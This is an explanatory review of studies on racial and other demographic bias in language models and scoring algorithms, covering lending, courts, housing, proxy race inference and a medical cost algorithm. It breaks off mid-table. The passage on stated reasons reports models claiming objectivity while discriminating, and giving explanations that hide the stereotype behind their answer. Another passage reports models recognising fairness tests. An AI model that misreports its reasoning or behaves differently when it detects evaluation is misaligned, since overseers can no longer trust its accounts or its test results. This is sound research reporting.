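Mortgage applications suit paired-input tests because a lender has no legitimate reason to change its answer when only the applicant's race changes. Bowen, Stein and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). The expanded version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), uses 1,000 real US applications from 2022. The researchers made six versions of each application, pairing each of three credit scores with a Black and a white applicant, for a total of 6,000 prompts. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to approve or reject each loan and choose an interest rate.

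The researchers also signalled race less directly, through names and through cities with many or few Black residents:

| Signal of race | Approval gap (percentage points) | Interest rate gap (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated | 8.5 | 0.35 |
| Stated, with an instruction to "use no bias" | About 0 | 0.14 |
| Applicant's name | 1.3 | 0.10 |
| Applicant's city | Not significant | 0.06 |

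All the gaps disadvantaged Black applicants. The word "Black" reduced the chance of approval as much as a drop of about 120 points in a white applicant's credit score would have. The gaps were larger for riskier loans. On a loan of average size, a Black applicant with a credit score of 654 would have paid about $35,700 more interest over 30 years than an otherwise identical white applicant.

All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. The approval gaps were less consistent, partly because Meta's two models approved almost everyone. GPT-4 Turbo also treated 70-year-olds slightly worse than 30-year-olds, but showed no significant difference between men and women.

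Data on 1,000 loans that lenders had granted do not support the idea that race helped GPT-4 Turbo predict who would repay. Bowen and colleagues found that Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. The model recommended similar interest rates for borrowers of similar credit risk when it was not given their race, but higher rates for Black borrowers when it was. The sample excludes everyone whom the lenders had rejected.

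In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) suspect that instructions as short as "use no bias" appear to succeed because they hide a bias without removing it. They tested five open models from 2024 and edited the models' internal values instead, which reduced the racial gaps by a third on average and by up to 70%. It can also be hard to say whom a model favours. In one of their examples, a Mistral model offered Black applicants with low credit scores higher interest rates but was more confident about approving them.

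### Newer models and applicants' names

Later models seem to react much less to names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, identical applications under different names. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in lending, hiring and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. Ratings for Black applicants were about 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale.

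When four candidates had the same file and different names, the models always ranked them equally, but in 89% of cases they described the request as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore disguised other tests by giving the candidates files of varying quality. The models gave that description unprompted for only 2% of these, and their rankings still showed no significant difference by race. In lending, though, the disguised test could have missed a penalty of up to 0.13 places in the ranking. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about as much as any demographic effect in the rankings.

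### Equal approvals, different internal values

A model whose decisions don't depend on applicants' names may still process those names differently. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England looked for such a difference in three open models. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans.

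Gemma 3, the model they studied most closely, approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decision differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. With so few disagreements, the true gap is unlikely to exceed about 0.8 percentage points, less than the 1.3 points Bowen and colleagues measured for names in GPT-4 Turbo. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 also treated the two sets of names equally.

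A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. To compare applicants inside the model, the researchers took the list at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They subtracted the White applicant's list from the Black applicant's and averaged the result over all pairs. In Gemma 3, the size of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

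The average difference grew roughly in proportion to the lists themselves. It was about 1% of the size of an applicant's whole list at both layer 24 and layer 46.

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to Gemma 3's internal values as the model processed applications from 32 White applicants it had previously approved. In layers 18 to 24, the largest multiple turned almost all the approvals into rejections. Adding the same kind of difference in later layers had little effect. But when they added the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, multiplying it by 10 was enough to reverse every approval. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model retains information about race that is relevant to its decisions and suppresses its influence before answering.

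The experiment shows that the signal can change a decision when someone amplifies it, but not that it does so in ordinary use. Swapping one name for another adds the difference once, on average, while the experiment added it 40 times. If the difference is 1% of the size of the list, adding it 40 times changes the list by about 40%, far more than an applicant's name would. In the original comparison of 1,500 pairs, the signal was at its natural strength and produced no measurable gap.

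The researchers also ran a placebo test, in which both names in a pair came from the same racial group. The average difference was much smaller, and amplifying it reversed far fewer decisions. Changing a name therefore does not by itself produce such a large average difference. The placebo differences were also smaller when measured as normalised distances, which divide the difference by the average size of the lists, so the larger racial difference was not simply due to larger numbers throughout.

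Neither check shows that the direction of the racial signal affects decisions more than another direction would at the same size. The placebo signals were smaller than the racial signal, so multiplying them by 40 also produced a weaker intervention. A fairer comparison would scale the placebo signal, or a random one, to the size of the racial signal, but the paper describes no such control. The same problem affects the signal from layer 46, which was larger than the one it replaced at layer 24. The two lists of names may also differ in the social class they suggest, which a comparison within one racial group would not reveal.

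The effect also depended on the direction of the intervention. In Gemma 3, moving rejected Black applicants towards the White average rarely led to approval. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this asymmetry as a hidden directional bias, but the rejected applicants may have been further from the threshold, since the model rejected nearly three-quarters of all applications. Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern, with the greatest effect on decisions about Black applicants. In Llama 3.1, the interventions made the output incoherent before they could reliably reverse decisions. These results do not support the claim that language models in general have a suppressed bias against Black borrowers.

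The researchers found that prompting or further training could make Gemma 3 treat the two groups unequally. Lenders therefore have a reason to keep testing, because they cannot assume that a fair result will still hold after the system changes.

### Dialect in imaginary trials

The best-known experiment on court decisions is by Hofmann and colleagues, who signalled race only through dialect. They used tweets to test 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. One set paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with their translations into standard English. Another contained unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which differed in topic as well as wording.

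In the first imaginary trial, the prompt accused someone of an unspecified crime and offered one of that person's tweets as the only evidence. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to conviction and acquittal. This trial produced the conviction rates given earlier (68.7% and 62.1%). In the second, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the model chose between life imprisonment and death. It chose death in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

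Both rates combine the translated tweets with the unrelated ones, though the two sets gave similar results overall. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard writing could explain the stereotypes.

The tweets had nothing to do with any crime (one was about being happy to wake up from a bad dream), so a sensible answer would have been to refuse to convict anyone. With no relevant evidence, the model's choice could depend only on the wording of the prompt and the tweet. The experiment therefore shows that dialect can influence a verdict, but the gap of 6.6 percentage points is a poor estimate of the effect in a case with witnesses and documents.

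In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), language models rewrote financial complaints to a US regulator in 36 styles, which varied with the writer's apparent age, education, social class and type of home area. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Complaints in older, college-educated and higher-class styles did slightly better, but on 1,000 new complaints, no gap in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded 0.5 percentage points. The systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to changes in the relevant facts than to changes in style.

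Individual customers had more reason to worry about arbitrary decisions than about group bias. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases, and most of this variation had little to do with the writer's apparent group. Some of the variation may come from errors in the rewriting, because two models that checked a sample found important factual changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites. Priest also tried converting every complaint into one plain style before the decision, which removed most of GPT-4o mini's gaps by education and class but reversed two gaps in another system. None of the styles was African American English, so the study does not contradict Hofmann and colleagues' findings.

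### Dialect bias in later models

Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models had weaker stereotypes about African Americans when the prompt named the group, but stronger ones when only the dialect revealed it. Training on human feedback improved the models' stated attitudes but had no clear effect on their reaction to dialect. The researchers suggest that developers have removed open racism because they test for it, but have not noticed the dialect prejudice.

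The reward models used in such training may contribute. They grade possible answers, and the language model learns to produce answers that get high grades. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models generally graded answers in White Mainstream English higher than answers in African American Language, even when the user had written in the latter. This preference affects how a model writes, but would not by itself make it harsher towards a defendant.

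Stereotypes about dialect persist in later models. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models, including DeepSeek-V3, to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. Tweets in African American English got worse ratings than their translations, and the gap widened when both versions appeared together. A system that compares two witnesses' statements might have the same problem. Further training towards equal ratings reduced the gap for some traits when tweets appeared one at a time, but the improvement was unreliable in side-by-side comparisons.

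Naming the dialect made the ratings more unequal, but Hofmann and colleagues found more positive attitudes when they named the racial group. The results may be compatible, because telling a model that a text is in a particular dialect differs from asking what it associates with African Americans.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tried to separate race from the social prestige of a dialect. They gave ten open models 260 statements in four varieties of English and measured the probability of words describing a tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, did better than standard American English for tenants but worse in the more personal settings. Both race and prestige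 seem to matter, although a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, which two native speakers checked.

Both studies measured associations and ratings rather than verdicts, so they are good evidence that dialect stereotypes persist but weaker evidence that newer models would convict speakers of African American English more often.

### Predicting sentences

Earlier work on court records mostly compared a model's accuracy for different groups. FairLex, a benchmark that Ilias Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2022, did this for classifiers trained on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the US Supreme Court, Switzerland and China. Such a comparison can show that a model is less accurate for one group, but not whether its output for the same defendant would change if they belonged to another group.

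Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, answered that second question for Chinese criminal cases. They started with 1,100 real judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial. They left out crimes for which the detail could legally matter, such as bribery when they changed the defendant's occupation. The resulting dataset, JudiFair, has 177,100 versions of the cases and covers 65 such details. They then asked 16 models to predict the length of the prison sentence.

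The experiments measured three kinds of unfairness: bias, unequal accuracy and inconsistency. A model can show one without another. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women. A model that predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women is biased against women, but its errors are equally large for both sexes. A model that predicts 150 months for men and 200 for women is both biased against women and less accurate for them. Inconsistency is how often the prediction changes at all when a detail is changed.

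With the models set to be as predictable as possible, changing a detail altered the sentence in more than 15% of cases on average. This figure probably overstates the effect of the details, because models can answer the same prompt differently even at that setting, and Hu and colleagues did not subtract this variation.

The evidence of bias in a consistent direction is stronger. In 14 of 15 models, more details had a statistically significant effect than chance would explain. That calculation assumes the tests are independent, but they are not, because they use the same judgments and the same model. It is more convincing that particular effects recur across models. The defendant's wealth, for example, had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age did in only one. When a defendant's sex mattered, women generally received shorter sentences, and when household registration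 mattered, rural defendants tended to receive longer ones. Research on human courts has found both patterns. However, a count of significant effects does not measure how many months each detail added to a sentence.

More accurate models were also more biased. They may have learned to reproduce the biases of real judges, whose sentences served as the correct answers. Random variation could also explain the pattern, because models with less consistent answers showed fewer significant biases, and so did the same models when the researchers made their answers more random. A model can therefore look fairer because its decisions are erratic.

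None of the models predicted sentence lengths accurately. Their predictions were off by an average of 65 months, and the average error was 219% of the actual sentence. A prediction that is too short can be off by at most 100%, so some predictions must have been far too long.

Newer and larger models were no fairer. However, most of the models tested were small or medium-sized and lacked step-by-step reasoning, and all date from mid-2025 or earlier. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) describes JudiFair as the first large-scale test of its kind and notes that the test covers only Chinese law. These language models work differently from the risk scores that US courts use, such as COMPAS.

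### Advice that depends on who asks

Far more people are likely to ask a language model for advice than to have one judge them. Alejandro Salinas, Amit Haim and Julian Nyarko used 42 prompt templates to test whether advice varies with the name of the person it concerns. According to Young and Matthews, names associated with racial minorities and women led to worse advice, and Black women fared worst. The questions covered matters such as negotiating the price of a car, which is quite different from legal advice.

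In their tests with legal questions, Tonneau et al. and Neplenbroek et al. found effects that were small or depended on the cue. Both teams asked short questions, but a client's full case file would give a model many more cues.

The US Fair Housing Act forbids estate agents from steering buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, asked seven models to recommend postcodes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. The prompts described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or White, or did not mention race.

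In every city, at least one model was more likely to recommend areas with many Black residents to Black buyers and areas with many White residents to White buyers. Adding preferences, such as a short commute or a safe area, usually increased the number of models that did this. The results for Hispanic buyers varied, and some models steered them away from mainly Hispanic areas. These buyers had not asked to live among people of their own group, though some buyers may want to. Because the prompts stated the buyer's race, the study does not show what the models would infer from a name or writing style.

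### Stated reasons

A lender or judge who asks a model to explain its decision gets only weak evidence about hidden bias, because the model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. The explanation can give reasons that would justify the decision, whether or not they produced it.

When Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate when evaluating loans, it answered that it used objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics. Yet it approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than white ones. Claude 3 Opus answered almost every prompt about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black one. Its stated reason for refusing was often that lending decisions should not depend on race. When it did answer, it approved Black applicants 9.8 points less often than identical white ones.

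A model's explanation of one decision is harder to get wrong than a general promise of fairness, but it can still be unreliable. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model ambiguous questions about two people, with a weak clue about each, and then swapped the clues. A model that relied on the clues should have changed its answer. The models often chose the person who fitted a stereotype both times, citing whichever clue supported that choice and not mentioning the stereotype.

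Race and sex have also affected later models' hiring decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) added realistic details about the employer to prompts that had previously produced equal treatment. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex had played a part.

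A model's answer can also depend on how someone asks the question. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered a list of possible purposes for a request, the models identified 70% of the disguised fairness tests as fairness tests. They gave the same answer for 74% of requests in which all the candidates came from the same demographic group, so the 70% figure is not good evidence that they recognized the tests. If a reviewer asks "Did race affect this decision?", the wording may likewise influence the answer more than the decision itself does.

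An explanation that leaves out race may still be accurate. For most of the mortgage pairs in Tripathy and Buckmann's study, changing the name made no difference, so a full explanation would not have needed to mention it. In the other 22 pairs, an explanation that left out the name would have been incomplete, but nobody could have known that from reading it. Finding out requires changing the name and running the model again. This is harder when the cue is a dialect, because a reviewer must rewrite the whole statement without altering its meaning, and harder still when the model has inferred race from many small details that nobody has identified.

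## Estimating disparities when race or sex is not recorded

Tests with invented applicants can't measure how often a real lender turns down Black applicants. The lender's own records could be used for this if they included race, but most don't. US law requires mortgage lenders to collect race but generally bars lenders from collecting it for credit cards, car loans and student loans. The ban keeps race out of the lender's model, but it also leaves auditors without that information. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) describes a narrow exception that lets lenders invite applicants to identify their race voluntarily, provided the answers are used only to check compliance.

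Medical records lack race data for other reasons. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, report that US health plans and providers don't have these data for most of their members and patients, because collecting them is expensive and many people fear that disclosure will lead to discrimination. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. Sex can also be missing, and Wang and colleagues give the example of job applicants who withhold it in fields dominated by the other sex.

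### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Auditors usually fill the gap with BISG, which starts from census figures on how people with each surname describe their race, then adjusts them using the person's address:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s the surname and g the area, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and that a Black person is four times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's area. The weights are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.6/2.2, or about 73%. The area need not be mostly Black for this to happen. If the country has five White residents for every Black one, the area has four Black residents for every five White ones.

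The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. If Black and White people with this surname were equally likely to live in the area, the address would add no information, and the right answer would still be 40%. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, note that relatives often share a surname and live near one another. The assumption can also fail when racial categories are broad. For example, McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, note that Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern US and to have a high income. The census also undercounts minorities, and a lender's applicants may differ from the census population.

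Even so, the probabilities are fairly well calibrated in practice. A variant called *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the census surname figures with lists of names for each group and does as well as ordinary BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina. It has also predicted religious sect in Lebanon.

Good probabilities can still produce poor labels. Xin and colleagues compared 1.85 million North Carolina voters' own statements of their race with the likeliest group according to a version of BISG that also uses first names. The label was right for 81% of voters overall, but the errors were uneven:

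| Group | Of voters given this label, share who belong to the group | Of voters in the group, share given this label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 86% | 91% |
| Black | 74% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 74% | 79% |
| Asian | 67% | 57% |
| Other | 20% | 13% |

The method labelled almost a third of Black voters (140,072) as White, but only 82,036 White voters as Black. Xin and colleagues nevertheless describe the errors between the two groups as comparatively balanced.

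### How the guesses distort a gap

To compare approval rates, an auditor can assign each applicant to one group when the probability of membership passes a cut-off, or count the applicant partly in each group, using the probabilities as weights. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary lender and two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. The rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has the reverse. The auditor knows only where applicants live, so a 50% cut-off puts everyone in the rich neighbourhood into group A, while weighting counts each of them as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B.

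The first two policies in this table come from Chen and colleagues. The third is the second with the two groups' approval rates swapped. Gaps are in percentage points, in favour of group A.

| Approval rates | True gap | Cut-off | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rich: everyone; poor: nobody | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Rich: A 70%, B 80%; poor: A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Rich: A 80%, B 70%; poor: A 30%, B 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

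With the cut-off, the auditor is only comparing the two neighbourhoods. Under the third policy, the lender approves 77% of applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 23% in the poor one, and the auditor mistakes this difference for the gap between the groups.

Weighting does better but assumes that the lender treats neighbours alike, whatever their group. Under the third policy, group A's 10-point advantage over its neighbours contributes 10 points to the true gap and only 1.6 to the estimate. Unequal treatment of otherwise similar neighbours is what an auditor looking for discrimination most wants to find, and weighting misses most of it. Chen and colleagues prove that, with two groups and a large sample, the error in the estimated approval rate for group u is

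−E[Cov(1{A = u}, Y | Z)] / P(A = u)

where Y is approval and Z is whatever the auditor uses to infer the group. The covariance measures whether members of the group do better than other people with the same Z. If they do, the estimate for their group is too low.

In principle, weighting gives the right gap for a blind algorithm if Z includes every input the algorithm uses. Two people with the same Z then always get the same decision, so the covariance is zero. But the auditor would need the probability of each race given a person's whole credit file, and census tables contain only names and places.

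Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. They inferred race from address alone because the public data omit surnames. The cut-off overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement. The share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%, and those still labelled Black or Hispanic lived in the most segregated areas, where approval rates for their group were lowest.

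Audits that use regression to adjust for other factors have the same problem. Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for a standard driver of their age and sex in their postcode. By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters. Mixing people from several groups under each label would by itself have shrunk this gap to $1.71. The gap by inferred race was instead $3.42, because the labelling errors varied with the racial make-up and wealth of the postcode, as did the premiums. Adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment left a gap of $1.74 by self-reported race and $2.27 by inferred race. These premiums varied only by postcode, age and sex, so a method that relies on addresses probably distorts them more than it would distort prices that also depend on driving record.

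### Which gaps the data can pin down

Kallus and colleagues study what an auditor can learn from two separate datasets, one linking names and addresses to decisions and the other linking the same details to race. Unless names and addresses perfectly predict either race or the decision, more than one size of racial disparity fits the data, even if the data are unlimited.

The imaginary lender shows how wide the range can be. Under the third policy, the auditor sees 77 approvals in the rich neighbourhood and 23 in the poor one. The approvals could include all 70 of group A's rich applicants and 23 of its 30 poor ones, which would put A ahead by 86 points. Or they could include all 30 of group B's rich applicants and 23 of its poor ones, which would put B ahead by 6 points. The true gap of 30 points lies between these extremes, but the auditor can't identify it from the data. Under the first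 policy, the neighbourhood fully determines the decision, so the gap can only be 40 points.

The ranges were similarly wide for real mortgage applications. In a sample of 14,903, Kallus and colleagues inferred race from county, income or both. Every range for the gap between one race and the rest included the true figure, but also zero. Adding income to county barely narrowed the ranges.

The results were clearer in a second case, where an algorithm recommended high or low doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,891 patients. The researchers asked how often it recommended a high dose to patients who needed one. Variants of two genes predict both the right dose and a patient's race, so they were much more informative than an address. They were enough to establish that the algorithm did worse for Asian patients than for others, but not whether it did worse for Black or White patients.

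I think reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number, but a regulator can do little with a range from −6 to 86. Narrowing it requires better data or an assumption.

### Correcting the estimate with surnames

McCartan and colleagues assume, unlike weighting, that surname has no bearing on the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and share the same other recorded characteristics. Under this assumption, if outcomes still differ by surname among people matched on area and those characteristics, the difference must come from race.

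Suppose that in one area, 80% of applicants with the first of two equally common surnames are Black, as are 20% of those with the second, and the rest are White. The lender approves 56% of the first set and 74% of the second. If b and w are the approval rates for Black and White applicants, then

0.8b + 0.2w = 56 and 0.2b + 0.8w = 74

The solution is b = 50 and w = 80, a gap of 30 points. Weighting the same data gives a gap of only 10.8 points. The BIRDiE method applies this reasoning to thousands of surnames at once and allows for chance variation.

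In a test on North Carolina voters, the share registered as Democrats was 54.6 points higher among Black voters than among White voters. Weighting estimated this gap at 24.1 points, while BIRDiE estimated it at 48.5, reducing the error by about 80%. When applied to US tax records, which do not include race, BIRDiE estimated that Black and Hispanic filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction at much lower rates than White and Asian filers. Differences in home ownership could not fully explain this disparity.

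The correction fails if the decision-maker reacts to the surname itself, which would be a serious problem in an audit of a language model that reads applicants' names. Weighting, by contrast, is more plausible when someone judges applications on paper without meeting the applicants. Broad racial categories can also break the correction's assumption. For example, the surname Gupta predicts income among Asian Americans. McCartan and colleagues offer an adjustment that uses data on more specific ethnic groups. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) suggests dropping the address and using surnames alone when location itself affects approval. The estimate then remains valid in large samples but becomes less precise.

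### Fair to the guess, unfair to the person

Developers sometimes use an inferred attribute to adjust a model as well as to audit it. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* gives a simple example of how this can go wrong. Two equally large groups have scores between 0 and 1. In the first group, 80% score below 0.5 and the rest above 0.75. In the second, everyone scores above 0.5. A developer who assigns everyone below 0.5 to the first group and everyone else to the second classifies 90% of people correctly.

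The developer now adds 0.3 to the score of everyone guessed to be in the first group and subtracts 0.2 from everyone else's. Both guessed groups then have the same spread of scores, from 0.3 to 0.8, so an audit using the same guesses would find no difference. But 40% of the true first group score below 0.55, compared with 60% of the true second group, so with a pass mark of 0.55 their pass rates would differ by 20 percentage points.

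An adjustment designed with people's true groups can also fail if the developer has to apply it using guessed groups. In the paper's other example, the adjusted scores would have had the same distribution in both groups if the adjustment had used each person's true group. When the guesses were right for 75% of people, 25% of one group and 50% of the other scored above 0.625.

### Small groups, broad categories and whose label counts

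Inference is least reliable for small groups, because even a low error rate among everyone else can add many people who don't belong. Suppose that 100 of a lender's 10,000 applicants are Asian women over 60. A method that identifies all 100 but also mislabels 1% of the other applicants adds 99 people, so about half of the labeled group is wrong. Even with perfect labels, an approval rate of 50% among 100 applicants would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction because of chance alone.

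Broad categories hide differences even when the labels are right. If a lender treats Vietnamese applicants badly and Indian applicants well, the average for "Asian" may look normal.

BISG estimates the race that people would report to the census, but a doctor or loan officer reacts to the race they perceive, and the two can differ. For some systems, neither kind of racial label is ideal. Wang and colleagues cite the Gender Shades study of facial analysis software, which grouped faces by skin type instead because racial labels change over time and between places, and people with the same label can look very different.

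### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even if a lender knew every applicant's race, it could not directly count the rejected applicants who would have repaid, because it observes repayment only on loans it makes.

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups and approves 60 from each, and 54 of each 60 repay. The records for the two groups look identical. But if 10 of the rejected applicants in group A and 30 in group B would have repaid, the lender approved 84% of A's creditworthy applicants (54 of 64) and only 64% of B's (54 of 84). Depending on how many of the 40 rejected applicants in each group would have repaid, either figure could be anywhere from 57% to 100%.

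Comparing default rates among approved borrowers is not enough to show whether a lender held each group to the same standard. As Coots and colleagues explain, a lender that measures risk perfectly and rejects everyone with a default risk above 10% would still see a higher default rate in one group if more of that group's approved borrowers were close to the limit. Their audit used BISG and could observe repayment only for loans that the platform had funded.

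Similarly, in medicine, if a model advises against a scan and the patient never has one, the hospital may never record the illness the model missed. A group that gets fewer scans would then appear to have fewer missed cases. To learn these missing outcomes, a lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject and accept the losses, but a hospital can only test more people than its model recommends.

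### Asking people, and protecting their answers

The most reliable remedy is to ask applicants their race and sex. Mortgage lenders already do, and their records made it possible to measure how inaccurate the substitutes for this data are. US small-business lenders are due to follow under a rule that took effect on 30 June 2026 and requires compliance from 1 January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. Mondaq's *CFPB Finalizes Slimmed Down Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* explains that lenders must keep applicants' answers from the staff who decide on loans. Auditors can still use the data.

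The rule is narrower than the version the bureau adopted in 2023. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* reports that it drops the detailed racial and ethnic categories, the reasons for denial and the price of the loan. An auditor could therefore use the data to find a gap in approvals but not in interest rates. The bureau will also no longer automatically treat a low response rate as evidence that a lender discouraged applicants from answering. If the applicants who most fear discrimination decline to answer, the gap among the rest could be misleading. The first reports are due in June 2029, so nobody yet knows how complete the answers will be.

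Insurance regulators are more open to inference. Xin and colleagues describe a draft testing framework in Colorado and a circular letter in New York that both raise the possibility of inferring race. Their own premium results are a reason for caution, and the researchers suggest third-party audits and private linkage of insurers' records to demographic data held elsewhere.

Another option is randomised response, a survey technique for sensitive questions. Each applicant privately tosses two coins and names the wrong group if both land heads, and the right one otherwise. No single answer then reveals anyone's group for certain. Under the imaginary lender's third policy, the approval rates would be 57.5% for people who said A and 42.5% for people who said B. When the groups are equally large, the coins halve the gap on average, so the auditor doubles the observed 15-point gap to recover the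 true gap of 30 points. This works because the coin tosses, unlike errors in BISG, are unrelated to where people live or what they earn. However, the auditor needs about four times as many applicants for the same precision, and the applicants must trust the procedure enough to follow it.

A lender that cannot ask all its applicants their race could ask a random sample and compare their answers with BISG's estimates. The comparison would show how often BISG mislabels the lender's applicants and whether mislabeled applicants are more or less likely to get a loan.

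## Audits of health and credit models against real outcomes

An outcome audit compares the model scores behind past decisions with what later happened to the people scored. The auditor checks whether people from different groups who had similar scores also had similar outcomes. If Black patients are much sicker than White patients with the same score, the score understates Black patients' needs.

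An audit against real outcomes covers real patients and borrowers, and it works even if the auditor knows nothing about the model's inputs. The result depends heavily on whether the auditor checks the model against its proxy target or against the quantity the proxy stands in for, as the best-known audit of a medical algorithm found.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a team of dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so they use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital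 automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. If a patient scored above the 55th, it asked their doctor to consider enrolling them.

The researchers had scores, medical records and bills for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Measurements such as blood tests also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Based on other studies, the difference in diabetes severity alone would correspond to a 30% difference in death rates.

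When the researchers instead compared the scores with total medical spending, which the developers had trained the algorithm to predict, the algorithm was well calibrated for both Black and White patients. Among patients with a median score, the next year's care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The algorithm could pass one test and fail the other because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. When the researchers matched patients on the specific conditions, the difference was still $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

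Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Even insured patients may struggle to reach a clinic if they lack transport or can't leave work, and these problems affect Black patients more often because they are more likely to be poor. Distrust and doctors' attitudes may also contribute. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, those with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

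Adding race to the inputs would not have solved the problem, because the algorithm already predicted each group's costs about correctly. As long as it predicted cost accurately, it had to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

The number of recorded conditions excludes illnesses that doctors missed, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one. The audit also relies on the programmes' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care.

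### How much a different target would change

The study's most quoted result is that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers calculated this by replacing White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

That figure measures the size of the disparity, but it doesn't predict what a better algorithm would achieve. The simulation used each patient's actual illness, information that no algorithm has in advance. It also never replaced anyone above the cut-off with a sicker White patient from below it, so it raised the Black share by more than selection on illness alone would have.

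The researchers' other experiments give a more realistic estimate. They trained three new algorithms the same way on the same inputs, again without race, but each to predict a different target. The table describes the 3% of patients each algorithm scored highest.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
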